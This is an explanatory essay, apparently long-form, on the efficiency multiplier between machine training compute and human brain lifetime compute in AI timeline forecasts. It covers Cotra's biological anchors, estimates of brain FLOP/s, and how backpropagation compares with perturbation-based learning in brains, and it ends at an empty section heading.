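# Whether brains or gradient-trained networks should learn more from each unit of computation

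## What the efficiency multiplier is and how it enters a forecast

The efficiency multiplier, M, is the amount of computation a machine uses to learn something divided by the amount a human brain uses to learn the same thing. Some forecasters of advanced AI rely on it because the brain is the only system that has certainly acquired general intelligence, and because they can estimate, very roughly, how much computation a brain performs while it grows up. Multiplying that amount by M gives a guess at the computation needed to train a machine of similar ability. The guess is only as accurate as the estimate of M, and serious writers' estimates range from far below one to a hundred thousand.

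### Networks, synapses and training computation

An artificial neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in encoded words or pixels, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs a prediction. Each connection between two units multiplies whatever passes along it by its own parameter. The closest equivalent to a parameter in a brain is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another, and this strength changes with experience. A human brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (1e14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros).

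Developers train a network by gradient descent. They show it a batch of examples, measure how wrong its predictions are, work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, and adjust all the parameters accordingly. They repeat this many thousands of times. These steps are all arithmetic, and the amount of computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations performed per second.

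In a plain network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per prediction, or two FLOP. Working out the corrections takes roughly four more, so a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per item of training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its training took 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP.

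### The multiplier and the lifetime anchor

$$M = \frac{\text{FLOP a machine needs to learn some competence}}{\text{FLOP a brain spends learning it}}$$

An M of 1,000 means that the machine needs a thousand times the brain's computation, and an M of 0.01 means that it needs a hundredth. Any reason to think machines need more computation therefore raises the estimate of M, and any reason to think they need less lowers it. The comparison requires the machine and the brain to reach the same competence. This condition is hard to meet, since no machine has ever learned exactly what a child learns.

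For the denominator most people use a sum from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A brain performs perhaps 1e15 FLOP/s, and a person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is the lifetime anchor. Its figure for the brain's speed comes from a report that Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. Cotra sketched the reasoning in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She said that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. In her account, computation inside neurons does not dominate, because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. The speed figure could be off by a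 couple of orders of magnitude, and M is inversely proportional to it. If a training run of 1e27 FLOP produced a machine that matched a human adult, M would be 1,000 for a brain of 1e15 FLOP/s and 100 for a brain of 1e16 FLOP/s.

### Where M sits in the forecast

Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold once many copies were at work. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explained in a 2022 summary, she split the problem in two: how much computation such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020, and how much a developer could afford in any later year. M belongs to the first half. In symbols, the forecast date is the first year t in which

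$$C(t) \times A(t) \;\geq\; 10^{24} \times M_{2020}$$

Here C(t) is the physical computation that the best-funded developer can buy for one training run, and A(t) is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Forecasters call their product effective compute.

Each tenfold increase in M delays the forecast date by the time effective compute takes to grow tenfold. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while the measured growth has been nearer 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in M therefore shifts the date by about 1.8 years at the slower rate and slightly less than one year at the faster rate. Setting M to 1,000 when the true value is 1 would make the forecast five and a half years too late at the slower rate and about three years too late at the faster rate.

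Dividing both sides of the inequality by A(t) turns the requirement into 1e24 times the M of year t's algorithms. A forecaster can therefore either start from the M of 2020 and let algorithms improve, or start from the M expected in a later year and leave out algorithmic progress up to that year. Choosing a low M because algorithms will improve, and then adding algorithmic progress, counts the same improvement twice.

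### Cotra's median of a thousand

Cotra multiplied the lifetime anchor by a probability distribution for M rather than a single value. The distribution has a median of about 3 orders of magnitude, a standard deviation of about 5, and a skew to the right, meaning a longer tail of high values. This implies an even chance that a thousand times a brain's lifetime computation would be enough, and great uncertainty about how much more would be needed if it weren't. If the distribution were symmetrical, one standard deviation either side of the median would run from an M of 0.01 to an M of 100 million. The skew brings the low end of that range closer to the median, but Cotra still allowed for the possibility that machines could learn with less computation than brains do.

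This put the median requirement at 1e27 FLOP, which Cotra then raised. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft II, with about 1e23 FLOP for around a million dollars. If that much computation were enough to train a transformative model, some company would presumably have done so already. She therefore set the probability of anything under 1e23 FLOP to roughly zero, left everything above 1e27 unchanged, and applied a penalty that shrank gradually between the two. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised the median to about 1e28. The final tenfold increase is based on what companies had failed to build by 2020, not on a comparison of brains and machines, and it applies only to the methods available at that date.

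Cotra gave the whole hypothesis a weight of about 5%, partly because of the same market argument and partly because researchers had trained many models on many tasks, and the models kept needing far more examples than a person does. She told Filan that she had heard people argue that a well-ordered curriculum would change this, but that she was not convinced.

### Running cost and training cost

Cotra put most of her weight on her neural-network hypotheses, which estimate training computation differently. They start from how much computation a finished model needs to run. She put this at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. That is one order of magnitude above the brain. She told Filan that she subtracted about one order because the model need not do everything a human brain does, then added a couple because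 human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones.

One order of magnitude in running cost does not stay one order in training cost. Her formula is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon (how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well), P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants fitted to data. The last term, K times P to the power α, is the number of separate lessons the model needs. In ordinary architectures P rises in step with F, so F enters the formula twice, once as the price of each second of experience and once through the amount of experience required. With her α of about 0.8, training cost grows as F to the power 1.8. Make the model ten times bigger and training costs some 63 times more, which she rounds to two orders of magnitude.

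The two kinds of factor are easy to confuse. Someone who says that machine learning is "ten times worse than the brain", meaning that it takes ten times as much computation to run, is committed to a multiplier far above ten if they also accept the rest of Cotra's formula. The table divides each of her medians by 1e24 to show the M it would imply if the whole gap were due to the machine's inefficiency.

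| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Weight | Implied M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e27 (1e28 after the cut) | 5% | 1e3 (1e4) |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 1e31 | 20% | 1e7 |
| Neural network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 3e34 | 30% | 3e10 |
| Neural network, long horizon (months to years) | 1e38 | 15% | 1e14 |
| Genome anchor (as many parameters as the genome has bytes) | 3e33 | 10% | 3e9 |
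| Evolution anchor (all nervous systems over evolutionary history) | 1e41 | 10% | 1e17 |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these are too low. Later forecasters used the high end of the range. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander's account of a successor model by Tom Davidson, takes 1e35 FLOP from Cotra's work as the compute needed for human-level AI, which is an M of 1e11 relative to the lifetime anchor.

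### Her four reasons for going upward

Cotra adjusts the lifetime anchor by three orders of magnitude, but adjusts the computation needed to run the model by only one. She gives four reasons for the larger adjustment, some better than others.

The best evidence comes from measured training runs. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens amount to about 100 human lifetimes of experience at the speed people read. OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2, used about 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar used 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative. This is solid evidence about data, but turning it into evidence about computation takes a further step, because total computation also depends on how much computation is used for each unit of data.

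She also carries over the point that if a machine has to be bigger than a brain, it will need more experience as well as more computation per second of experience. This overlaps with the argument from data. Both are reasons to expect machines to need more experience, so counting each in full would count some of that experience twice.

Cotra also drew on an analogy with other technology. Paul Christiano, who advised her on the draft, had compared human artefacts with their natural counterparts and found them typically 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse in energy use and 3 to 5 worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing an artefact than running it, so she leaned towards the larger penalty. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, objects that this counts the inefficiency of human technology twice, because expressing a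 brain in FLOP already describes it in terms of human machines. On the hardware he assumes, 1e15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts where a brain draws 20 watts, so the conversion already includes a loss of four orders of magnitude in energy efficiency. It would be a mistake to add three more because human artefacts are generally inefficient, and conclude that the simulation needs 200 megawatts.

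Byrnes is right about the hardware. That leaves the weaker argument that people may also design worse learning algorithms than evolution did, but we can't use cameras and solar panels to estimate how much worse. Even for physical artefacts, the comparison with nature depends on what we measure. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves, as Cotra pointed out to Filan, but are vastly more expensive to make.

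Cotra's remaining reason is that babies may be born with useful expectations about what a face looks like, how languages are structured, and how objects have edges and obey a rough physics. Even if engineers could build the same expectations into a machine fairly easily, they might need some trial and error to find out how, or the machine might need extra learning at the start to catch up. Cotra treats this as a modest addition, but it becomes the largest item on her list if the expectations turn out to be hard to supply.

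The artefact comparison is the only one of the four with a range that could be read as a value of M, but it also has the worst problem. Cotra acknowledged this, writing, "Somewhat arbitrarily, I settled on a median of ~3 OOM larger than the anchor." (OOM is order of magnitude.) The median factor of a thousand is a considered guess and should be treated as one. People who cite it without the spread of five orders of magnitude omit the more informative part of the estimate.

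### Learning from less data and learning with less computation

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data and compute-efficient if it needs little computation. People slide from one to the other constantly, and M concerns only computation. It is the product of two ratios:

$$M = \frac{\text{machine's seconds of experience}}{\text{brain's seconds of experience}} \times \frac{\text{machine's FLOP per second of experience}}{\text{brain's FLOP per second of experience}}$$

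Take two imaginary learners that end up equally good at the same job:

| | Experience | FLOP per second of experience | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1e9 seconds | 1e15 | 1e24 |
| Machine | 1e11 seconds | 1e12 | 1e23 |

The machine needs a hundred times as much data as the brain, so the brain is far more sample-efficient. But the machine uses a thousandth as much computation on each second of data, so it uses a tenth as much in total, and M is 0.1.

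GPT-3 looks a lot like that machine. It was trained on about 1e11 subjective seconds of text, or a hundred lifetimes of reading, yet its training used about 3e23 FLOP, less than a third of the lifetime anchor. Its M is not 0.3, because GPT-3 could not do what an adult can. But its example shows that heavy data use implies a high M only when combined with a claim about model size. Training a model that uses Cotra's preferred 1e16 FLOP per subjective second on GPT-3's 1e11 seconds would take 1e27 FLOP, which happens to equal her median for the lifetime anchor. Her scaling formula implies that a model that big needs far more experience. The short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP works out to around 1e15 subjective seconds, or a million lifetimes, so data accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude in that hypothesis's implied M, and compute per subjective second accounts for the other.

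The trade can also go the other way, since a learner might improve its sample efficiency by using more computation on each experience. In the comments on *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, one reader expects that whatever machines lack for human-like learning will require more computation in some form. Another thinks the brain is far more sample-efficient than existing networks, but bases a low estimate of the FLOP needed for superintelligence mainly on how little computation the brain seems to do. Both positions are coherent only because sample efficiency and computational efficiency are different things.

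### The multiplier of one year's algorithms and the lowest attainable

An estimate of M also needs a date, because learning algorithms change. GPT-3's hundred lifetimes of text are evidence about the algorithms of 2020. Many arguments about brains bear mainly on a different question, which is how low M could go with the best possible learning method. Neurons are slow and noisy and run on little energy, and a synapse can change only in response to local signals. If these limits make the brain learn less efficiently, a learner free of them could beat it, and the lowest attainable M is below 1. That would not show that any existing algorithm comes close to this minimum. GPT-3 had none of those limits and still fell well short of an adult's abilities.

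Byrnes makes the strongest claim about the floor, arguing that M should end up well below 1 after a few years of engineering. He assumes, without fully believing it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike today's networks, and that people will one day understand it. Simulating the neurons that run this algorithm would give an M of 1 by definition. Programming the algorithm directly should take far less computation, much as a laptop needs less computation to multiply two numbers than to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator. In one of his examples, a programmer could replace a ring of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity round and round with a single line of code that computes a sine.

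The denominator already includes some of that saving. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s allows one to ten operations each time a synapse fires, far fewer than a full simulation of the cell's chemistry would need, and Cotra describes the figure as the hardware needed if one already had the brain's "software". An M of 1 therefore corresponds to less computation than a brute-force simulation would take. Further savings are possible where a few operations can replace a whole circuit, as in the sine-wave example, but nobody knows how much of the brain's learning could be compressed that way.

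In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate both quantities. They extrapolate from the jump between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and assume that GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor. If the resulting model is exactly as capable as an adult human, M is 1e5, which they offer only as a rough guide. They then estimate that software could improve on the brain by another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, so the lowest attainable M would lie between 1e-4 and 1e-12. They call the piece a rough research note, and this range spans eight orders of magnitude. Part of the gain they expect comes from better lessons rather than a better learning rule, since people spend only a small fraction of their time in focused study and a machine could be taught far better throughout its training. M as defined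 here includes both effects.

In Cotra's forecast, the value of M in 2020 sets the starting computation requirement, and the lowest attainable M limits how far algorithmic progress can reduce it. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, up to a cap that varied with the hypothesis. That is an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year, whereas Alexander reports a measured rate of about 3-fold. If progress on the tasks that researchers measure carries over to everything a child learns, five years at Cotra's rate would reduce an M of 1,000 to about 270, and five years at the measured rate would reduce it to about 4. The lowest attainable M hardly matters for a forecast of the next few years unless algorithms are already near it, but over several decades it can determine whether the requirement is ever met.

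## Estimate how much computation a brain spends on learning

An estimate of M can be no more accurate than the 1e24 FLOP figure in its denominator. That figure is a computing speed multiplied by a length of time, and nearly all the disagreement is about the speed.

### Carlsmith's count of synapses and spikes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software, which is a different question from how many operations a brain performs. Carlsmith compares it to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning the smallest number that would do. He considers four methods and relies mostly on one, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals that pass between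 cells.

Most of those signals are spikes, the brief electrical pulses that a neuron sends to its synapses. For the effect of spikes at synapses he gets

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}\ \text{synapses}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\ \text{spikes/s}) \times (1\text{ to }100\ \text{FLOP per spike}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which used 100 spikes a second, because firing that often would take more energy than a brain has. The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from treating a spike as a single addition, which moves the receiving cell's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The high figure covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for anything else that the single addition omits.

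A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are a thousand times rarer than synapses, as Cotra notes, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, while it can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives, once every one to ten seconds. These two differences roughly cancel, so the computation needed for firing isn't negligible. Carlsmith therefore estimates it separately, at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The low end assumes a very simple artificial unit updated every 10 milliseconds. The high end assumes the classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane in more detail than he thinks is necessary.

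He allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, according to the experts he consulted, or triples it by the rule that training takes six FLOP per parameter. New connections grow too rarely to matter much. Over two weeks, adult mice replaced only 3–5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry many of their synapses. The allowance for learning therefore fits within his existing range, though he counts learning among his largest uncertainties.

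Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's task performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. Other estimates range from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second. They shouldn't add much confidence, because most of them do the same multiplication with different guesses for the synapse count and firing rate. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts 30 years of brain activity at 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP, or 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, a narrower range that is also centred on 1e15.

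### Byrnes's lower figure

Byrnes (2023) does the same multiplication in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* and gets a lower estimate. He thinks the count of 1e15 synapses comes partly from an unexplained number in a talk and partly from a calculation that assumed every neuron has as many synapses as the cortex's large pyramidal cells. He prefers 1e14 synapses, a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1 spike per second, and one FLOP per spike. That gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s, about what one RTX 4090 gaming card can perform.

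He then divides by perhaps another 100 because he expects programming the brain's algorithm directly to take less computation, though he says he isn't justifying the number. He illustrates the reduction with video game emulators. One programmer's perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz console, ran poorly on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines. That is about a hundredfold reduction, but the people who wrote the rougher emulators understood the console better than anyone understands the cortex.

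At 1e12 FLOP/s, twenty years of growing up would take 6e20 FLOP, or about three months on that gaming card. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that one consumer card would be enough for both training and running, and that training would take a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2e22, which would take the same card more than seven years. Training on a single card is therefore practical only at the lower estimate of 6e20 FLOP.

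The factor of 100 also belongs in M rather than in the baseline, because it describes how much more efficient a well-written program could be than a simulated brain. Someone who divides the baseline by 100 and then argues for an M below 1 because chips can take shortcuts has counted the same argument twice. Byrnes estimates that the brain itself performs 1e14 FLOP/s, or 6e22 FLOP over twenty years. His training figure of 6e20 FLOP is that baseline multiplied by an M of 0.01.

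David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, replied that the brain needs about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, where Byrnes allows about one. Dalrymple's figure is high because of learning, and he would go much lower for a brain that only had to run without learning. He expects each compartment of a neuron to behave like a system of about ten interacting variables, changing some 100 times a second in ways that affect what the cell stores. For 1e14 synapses over 3e8 seconds (roughly ten years), his estimate comes to 3e25 FLOP and Byrnes's to 3e22. Neither man has a measurement that would decide between them. Dalrymple's view also isn't fully independent of the earlier report, since Carlsmith interviewed him for it.

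### Computation inside single neurons

The argument for much higher estimates starts with dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can set off a local spike before any signal reaches the cell body, so a neuron may do more than add up its inputs.

Beniaguev and colleagues (preprint 2019, journal version 2021) tried to measure how much computation a single neuron does. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes and voltage millisecond by millisecond. This took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the currents through one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. By Carlsmith's calculation, the larger network takes about 2e10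 FLOP/s, and one for each of 1e11 neurons would take 2e21 FLOP/s. Over 1e9 seconds, that gives a lifetime baseline of 2e30 FLOP, two million times the usual one.

He doesn't treat this as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that the network's size is an upper bound, because a more thorough search might find a smaller network that does as well. They also required very precise predictions, and nobody knows whether the brain depends on that precision. He also objected that the work was unpublished, but it has since been published. In an older study by Poirazi and colleagues, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in another detailed neuron model, and a one-layer network explained 82%. Multiplying by 1e11 also makes the estimate high, because most neurons in the brain are not large cortical cells. Byrnes puts the neocortex at about 20 billion neurons, and counting only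 those would by itself cut the total to 4e20.

Carlsmith also reports an argument that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. A neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and passes the result through one 10-FLOP nonlinear step takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic branches first sum 100 inputs each and apply their own nonlinear steps, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises about elevenfold. But this limit assumes a model that already counts every input at every time-step. If an estimate counts only the computation for spikes, a thousand extra nonlinear steps per neuron could still multiply the total a thousandfold.

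More importantly, the computation needed to predict something doesn't measure the useful computation it performs. A forecaster may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but nobody could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. To avoid this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a real neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures, but Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical it would work.

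### What to count on each side

People who agree on the brain's speed can still disagree about how much of its activity counts as learning. Byrnes suspects that the vast majority of spikes serve ongoing thinking and play no part in changing the brain. If only 1% of the activity counted, the baseline would fall from 1e24 to 1e22 FLOP and M would rise a hundredfold. But a machine's training total includes the forward pass, in which the network makes the prediction it then corrects. Excluding that as well would remove only a third of the machine's total, so M would still be 67 times its original value.

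It makes more sense to count all the computation for both the brain and the network. A network has to make a prediction before it can correct it, and a brain presumably needs the activity it learns from. A network's training total also includes the computation spent on tokens it already predicts well, so the brain's total should include its uneventful hours.

Whether to count sleep matters much less. Cotra's 1e9 seconds includes nights, and leaving out eight hours in every 24 would raise M by half. Counting nights is fairer, because the sleeping brain reactivates some of the day's experience, and a machine's repeated passes over its data also count toward its computation.

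The number of years of learning to count depends on what the machine can do. Eighteen years is 5.7e8 seconds and 32 years is 1e9, so the choice changes M by a factor of 1.8. Eighteen years suits a machine with a school-leaver's abilities, and 32 suits one that can replace an experienced engineer. For rare skills, one lifetime is too little, because a Go champion is the best of many thousands of children who trained seriously. A developer whose program reaches that level in one run didn't have to train thousands of others to find it.

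How idle connections are counted can change M far more. Carlsmith's budget includes no computation for a synapse that receives no spike, whereas ordinary graphics cards carry out multiplications by zero and forecasters count them. Counting every synapse in the brain at every millisecond would give 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second, at one or more FLOP each. A commenter on Byrnes's post reaches 1e17 FLOP/s by assuming hardware that stores 1e15 possible connections, most of them zero, and runs through them all 100 times a second.

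Compared with the central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, this would lower M by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For a forecast, it is better to leave the brain's figure unchanged, because the developer has to pay for the wasted multiplications. But part of a high M then reflects the inefficiency of present-day hardware, and that part could disappear if chips were able to skip zeros, as some newer designs aim to do.

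### One machine under different baselines

Suppose a training run of 1e27 FLOP produces a machine that matches a human adult. The table shows its M under low, central and high sets of choices, with three of the disputed estimates for comparison.

| Choices | Brain FLOP/s | Seconds counted | Baseline FLOP | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: bottom of each range, waking hours to age 18 | 1e13 | 3.8e8 | 4e21 | 260,000 |
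| Byrnes, before his factor of 100, twenty years | 1e14 | 6.3e8 | 6e22 | 16,000 |
| Central: 32 years, nights included | 1e15 | 1e9 | 1e24 | 1,000 |
| Dalrymple, ten years | 1e17 | 3e8 | 3e25 | 30 |
| High: top of each range, 32 years, nights included | 1e17 | 1e9 | 1e26 | 10 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2e21 | 1e9 | 2e30 | 0.0005 |

M differs by a factor of about 26,000 between the low and high sets. The brain's speed accounts for a factor of 10,000, and years and nights together account for the remaining factor of less than three.

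The guesses for synapse count, firing rate and FLOP per spike are probably not all too high or all too low. If the three quantities are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, their product centres on 1e15 FLOP/s with a standard deviation of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. That is a fair measure of the uncertainty for someone who accepts the method, but it leaves out the chance that Dalrymple or Beniaguev and colleagues are right about what happens inside cells.

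How much this matters to a forecast depends on where M came from. If a forecaster calculates M from a real training run and multiplies it by the same baseline, the result is the computation used in that run, and any error in the brain's figure cancels. The error remains if M comes from a general argument about brains and machines, as Cotra's factor of a thousand did. Keeping that factor but replacing her baseline with Byrnes's 6e22 lowers the requirement from 1e27 to 6e25 FLOP. This brings the forecast date forward by about two years at the growth rate she assumed, or by a little over one year at the rate measured since.

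## Compare how brains and machines assign credit for errors

A machine could arguably learn more than a brain from the same number of FLOP. Gradient descent gives every parameter its own correction. A synapse seems to have far less information. It can respond to activity in the two neurons it joins, and to chemicals such as dopamine that reach large numbers of cells at once. Neither signal shows how much that synapse contributed to, say, a mispronounced word, which depends on everything that happens between the synapse and the muscles of the mouth. If the brain has to guess each synapse's contribution, it should need more experience to learn the same thing than a machine that can calculate each parameter's contribution. A machine that resembled the brain in every other way would then have an M below 1.

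Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to an error. The argument that gradient-trained networks should learn more from each unit of computation depends on two assumptions. The first, that machines can assign credit exactly with little computation, is true. The second, that the brain's substitute is much worse, is far less certain.

### Backpropagation with six weights

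Machines assign credit by backpropagation, which a very small network can illustrate. The network has two inputs, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) called A and B, and one output. The parameters on the connections are usually called weights. The inputs are 1 and 2. A's incoming weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so its activity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. B's are 1 and 0.5, so its activity is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The weights from A and B to the output are 2 and −0.5, so the output is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The correct output is 3. The error is usually defined as half the squared difference, which here is ½ × (3 − 1)² = 2.

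The backward pass starts at the output and works towards the inputs:

1. Raising the output slightly would change the error at a rate of 1 − 3 = −2.
2. Each output weight affects the output in proportion to the activity it carries. Its gradient (the rate at which the error changes as the weight rises) is −2 × 1 = −2 for A's weight and −2 × 2 = −4 for B's.
3. A affects the output through a weight of 2, so the error changes with A's activity at a rate of −2 × 2 = −4. For B the rate is −2 × −0.5 = 1.
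4. Multiplying these by the inputs gives the remaining gradients, which are −4 and −8 for the weights into A, and 1 and 2 for the weights into B.

Gradient descent now moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the output rises from 1 to 1.53 and the error falls from 2 to 1.08.

The forward pass took six multiplications, one per weight. The backward pass took eight, six to find the gradients and two to carry the error back to A and B. The first layer needs fewer multiplications in the backward pass because no earlier layer needs an error signal. In a deep network most weights are in later layers, so nearly every weight takes part in one multiplication going forward and two going back. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and found that the typical ratio of backward to forward computation is 2:1. The ratio can fall to 1:1 if the first layer accounts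 for most of the computation, or rise to 3:1 if the batches are so small that updating the weights takes as much computation as a forward pass.

Backpropagation finds the gradients for all of a network's weights with about as much computation as two forward passes. Without it, a developer could raise one weight a little, run the network again and measure the change in error. That takes an extra forward pass for every weight, or 175 billion passes to find one set of gradients for GPT-3.

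### What a brain would need in order to do the same

Step 3 used the strengths of the connections from A and B to the output, 2 and −0.5. A computer reads them from memory. A synapse passes signals in one direction, so in a brain the error would have to return through other fibres, whose synapses would need to keep matching those strengths as learning changed both sets. This is the weight transport problem. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance predicts, but not always. Even where both connections exist, something would have to keep their strengths aligned.

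The network also has to keep the signals from the two passes separate and store each neuron's activity until the error arrives, because steps 2 and 4 multiply an error by the activity that helped cause it. This is harder for speech and movement, where an error may result from something a neuron did many steps earlier. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backpropagation and the brain* that the standard method for such tasks would require each neuron to store its activity from many past moments. They suspect that the cortex relies on approximations such as eligibility traces, which are temporary records of a synapse's recent activity.

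Backpropagation can't adjust any weight until the output's error is known. In a network of a hundred layers, the first layer has to wait for the signal to pass through all the others and come back. A chip handles this by running operations in a strict order. In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) cite the brain's lack of such synchrony as a standard reason for thinking backpropagation biologically implausible. They add that the waiting also limits how far engineers can spread a model across machines.

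Another objection, that neurons send all-or-nothing spikes rather than precise numbers, now looks weaker. Lillicrap and his co-authors reply that a train of spikes is a noisy signal of an underlying firing rate, and that gradient descent works despite a lot of noise as long as the noise is unbiased.

Francis Crick wrote in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*. Few people now argue that the brain literally uses it. But M depends on how much worse the brain's actual method is than backpropagation, and the candidate methods differ enormously.

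### Learning from one shared score

The simplest candidate, weight perturbation, needs no backward signals at all:

1. Run the network on an example and record the error.
2. Add a small random amount to every weight and run the same example again.
3. If the error fell, move each weight in the direction of its random change. If it rose, move each weight the other way. Make the move proportional to the change in the error.

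In weight perturbation, a synapse needs only its own random change and a single number that the brain could broadcast to every cell, perhaps as a pulse of dopamine. This takes one extra forward pass. Averaging over several random changes before updating the weights gives a steadier estimate. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, counts P + 1 forward passes for P changes, because they can all share the first pass.

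Node perturbation adds the noise to each unit's total input instead of to its weights. A synapse then multiplies the change in the error by the receiving unit's noise and the sending unit's activity. The method needs slightly more information, all of it available at the synapse, and again requires one extra pass.

Both methods give the right answer on average, but any single answer is mostly noise. To see why, suppose d quantities (weights or units) have true gradients g₁ to g_d, and each receives independent random noise ξ from a normal distribution with variance σ². For small noise, the change in the error is the sum of every gradient times its own noise. The estimate for quantity i is that change multiplied by ξᵢ and divided by σ²:

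$$\hat g_i \;=\; \frac{\Delta E}{\sigma^2}\,\xi_i \;\approx\; g_i\,\frac{\xi_i^2}{\sigma^2} \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} g_j\,\frac{\xi_i\,\xi_j}{\sigma^2}$$

The first term averages to gᵢ, the right answer. The second averages to zero, but on any one trial it contains the effects of all the other quantities, because the single score mixes them together. The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_i) \;=\; g_i^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j^2$$

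If the gradients are all about the same size, the variance is d + 1 times the square of each one. Averaging K trials divides the variance by K, so it takes roughly d trials to make the noise as small as the gradient.

In the six-weight network, the squares of the gradients add up to 105. The weight from the first input to B has a gradient of 1. One trial of weight perturbation estimates that gradient with a variance of 106, or a standard deviation of about 10, so it takes an average over 106 trials to bring the standard deviation down to 1. Node perturbation, which adds noise to three units instead of six weights, needs 22 trials. Backpropagation computes the exact value with one forward and one backward pass.

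Ren and colleagues prove the same result for a layer with p inputs and q outputs, where the factor is pq + 1 for weight perturbation and q + 1 for node perturbation. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, those factors are about a million and about a thousand. They calculated the change in error exactly instead of measuring it by running the network twice, so more accurate scoring wouldn't reduce the noise, which comes from sharing the score among the weights or nodes. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) derives the same pattern for networks whose internal connections stay fixed while an output layer learns. There, the noise grows with the square of the number of units for weight perturbation and linearly for node perturbation.

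### How much slower perturbation should be

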